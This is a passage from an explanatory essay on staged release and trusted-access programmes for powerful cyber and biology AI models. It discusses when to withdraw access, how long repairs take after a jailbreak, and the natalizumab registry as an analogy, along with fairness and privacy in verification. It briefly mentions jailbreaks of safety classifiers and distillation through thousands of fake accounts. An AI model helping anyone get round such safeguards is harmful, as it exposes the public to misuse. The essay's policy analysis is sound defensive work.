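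Each stage also has to last long enough for harm to appear, which can take much longer in biology than in cybersecurity. But companies face commercial pressure to shorten stages. TechRadar reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for Astra's "messy rollout" within hours of the launch because paying customers were still waiting, and promised to get the model to everyone as quickly as possible. Customers had good reason to be annoyed, but a stage can't test whether wider access is safe if the company has already promised to move to the next stage.

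### Taking access away again

A developer can reverse a stage only if it notices the problem and acts on it. It should decide before the launch what would trigger a withdrawal, because afterwards it has customers to keep and can easily find reasons to wait. One confirmed case of severe harm should be enough. For less serious misuse, the developer can set the number of cases that would trigger a withdrawal.

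Suppose monitoring normally confirms five cases a month of members going beyond their approved use. If the cases are independent, a rule that suspends the programme at 12 cases in a month would cause a false alarm about once in 15 years. If misuse tripled, the rule would have about a four-in-five chance of suspending the programme each month. A limit of eight would detect smaller increases, but it would also cause a false alarm more than once a year.

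Switching the capability off before repairing its safeguards also gives attackers less time to misuse it. Suppose a developer takes two days to notice a serious jailbreak, one to decide what to do and seven to retrain the classifier. Attackers have ten days to use the jailbreak if the capability stays on during the repair, but only three if the developer switches it off first. Deeper weaknesses can take months to fix, so a developer shouldn't count on a quick repair.

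Switching a model off can be fast. In June Anthropic did it less than five hours after receiving the Commerce Department's letter. Deciding to do it may take longer, especially if the people on duty have to persuade executives that a jailbreak is serious. Someone should therefore have the authority to stop access at any hour without asking for approval, and should not lose a bonus for a false alarm.

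Withdrawing a capability becomes harder as more people depend on it. If a security company has built GPT-5.6-Cyber into its products, a sudden shutdown may leave its customers exposed during an attack. OpenAI's tiers partly solve this, because OpenAI can move a Red member back to Blue without cutting off all help. Developers could also rehearse a withdrawal early, when it would affect only a few hundred people.

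Withdrawing access does not erase what users have already learned. Withdrawal is still more effective for a cyber capability than for a biological one, because people can fix the flaw that an exploit uses, while a method for making a virus more transmissible may work for decades.

Published weights are the hardest to withdraw, because each copy works without the developer's servers and its owner has no reason to delete it. A model whose weights stay private can still leak some of its ability through *distillation*, in which someone trains another model on a large number of its answers. Anthropic says that distillers often work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting models can lack adequate safeguards. In September it blocked one known distillation technique for new accounts. Closing a distiller's accounts won't remove a restored ability that the copy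 has already learned.

### A drug that came back

The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab is a well-documented case of a treatment being withdrawn and later returned to use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in November 2004 after reviewing one year of results from two trials, one of which showed that it cut relapses by about two thirds. The manufacturers withdrew it in February 2005 because two patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a brain infection that often kills. Both had been taking the drug for more than two years, longer than the period the FDA had reviewed.

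Investigators then examined 3,116 people who had received the drug in trials. They confirmed three cases of PML, two of them fatal, and estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months of treatment. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000. In June 2006 the FDA allowed natalizumab back for relapsing forms of the disease, on condition that every patient, prescriber and infusion centre joined a registry. Doctors had to check each patient three and six months after the first dose, and every six months after that.

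The estimate held up fairly well. By early 2012 doctors worldwide had reported 201 cases among roughly 96,600 patients, or about 2 in 1,000, which was twice the original estimate but inside the interval. Researchers also knew by then who was most at risk. The risk was below 0.1 in 1,000 for patients with no antibodies to the virus that causes PML. It was about 11 in 1,000 for patients who had the antibodies, had earlier taken other drugs that suppress the immune system and had used natalizumab for more than two years. Doctors could now test for the antibodies and advise each patient based on their risk, much as a developer hopes to replace a broad restriction with a precise one.

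The FDA's decision was easier than a decision to restore a dangerous AI capability. The agency could count PML cases and knew how many people had taken the drug. It faced no adversary, whereas attackers can study an AI developer's checks and prepare for them. The patients who took the risk were also the ones who benefited, and they could refuse the drug, while a restored capability mostly endangers strangers who never agreed to the risk.

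A developer can still copy part of the approach. The registry covered every patient instead of relying on doctors to volunteer reports, and a trusted-access programme can likewise require all its members to be covered. The developer could then estimate how often common problems, such as stolen accounts, occur and which members are most at risk, as doctors did. It could not learn about attacks that kill thousands this way, because it would have no cases to study.

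### Who gets left out

In the first example, the checks turned away about 10,000 honest applicants to stop one attacker. Those rejections are likely to fall on independent researchers, small companies and people in countries that don't issue the right certificates, which is a more serious problem than random rejections would be. To address this, Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and approving some applicants by hand. That would help, although manual approval is also the step where a convincing false story is most likely to succeed.

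Wybitul responds to the wider complaint about unequal access by arguing that nobody has to be worse off. If a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, users who ignore the offer keep the access they already had. This is a good argument for having a programme, but it doesn't cover what happens later. Once the professionals who complained most have their own access, the developer has less reason to improve the filter for everyone else.

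People without access to the model can also benefit when others use it. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and that the browser's owners had fixed them, which makes anyone who updates Firefox safer. OpenAI also spent $1.2 million on a search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The search covered 948 issues, at roughly $1,270 each. CyberScoop describes them as vulnerabilities with working exploits, while TechCrunch describes them as potential issues with patches prepared. Such work does little for a hospital whose records system is used nowhere else. For that system to be checked, the hospital's own security staff, or a contractor it can afford, would need access.

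Some researchers complain that even Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They are right about any task those models can already do, but the complaint is weaker for tasks that only the strongest closed models can do, since attackers don't have that help either. OpenAI could address much of the complaint by letting Blue members use its models for any task the best open-weight model can do, and keeping the stricter checks for other tasks.

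Verification also reduces members' privacy, because it links a real name to every question. A biologist might hesitate to ask about a dangerous strain if the question could end up in a government file. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that protect users' identities. But a developer that can't connect suspicious questions to a person will find it harder to stop an insider, so members of the most permissive tiers probably have to accept closer monitoring than the public.

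The restriction of Mythos 5.1 to US organisations is the hardest exclusion to defend as fair, because foreign hospitals and power companies run much of the same software. American officials can more easily investigate and punish an American company for misuse, which is a reason to start with US organisations but a much weaker reason to keep out a Canadian power company that passes the same checks. A developer could make this and the other exclusions less arbitrary by publishing what applicants must show, and by giving those it rejects a reason and a chance to appeal.
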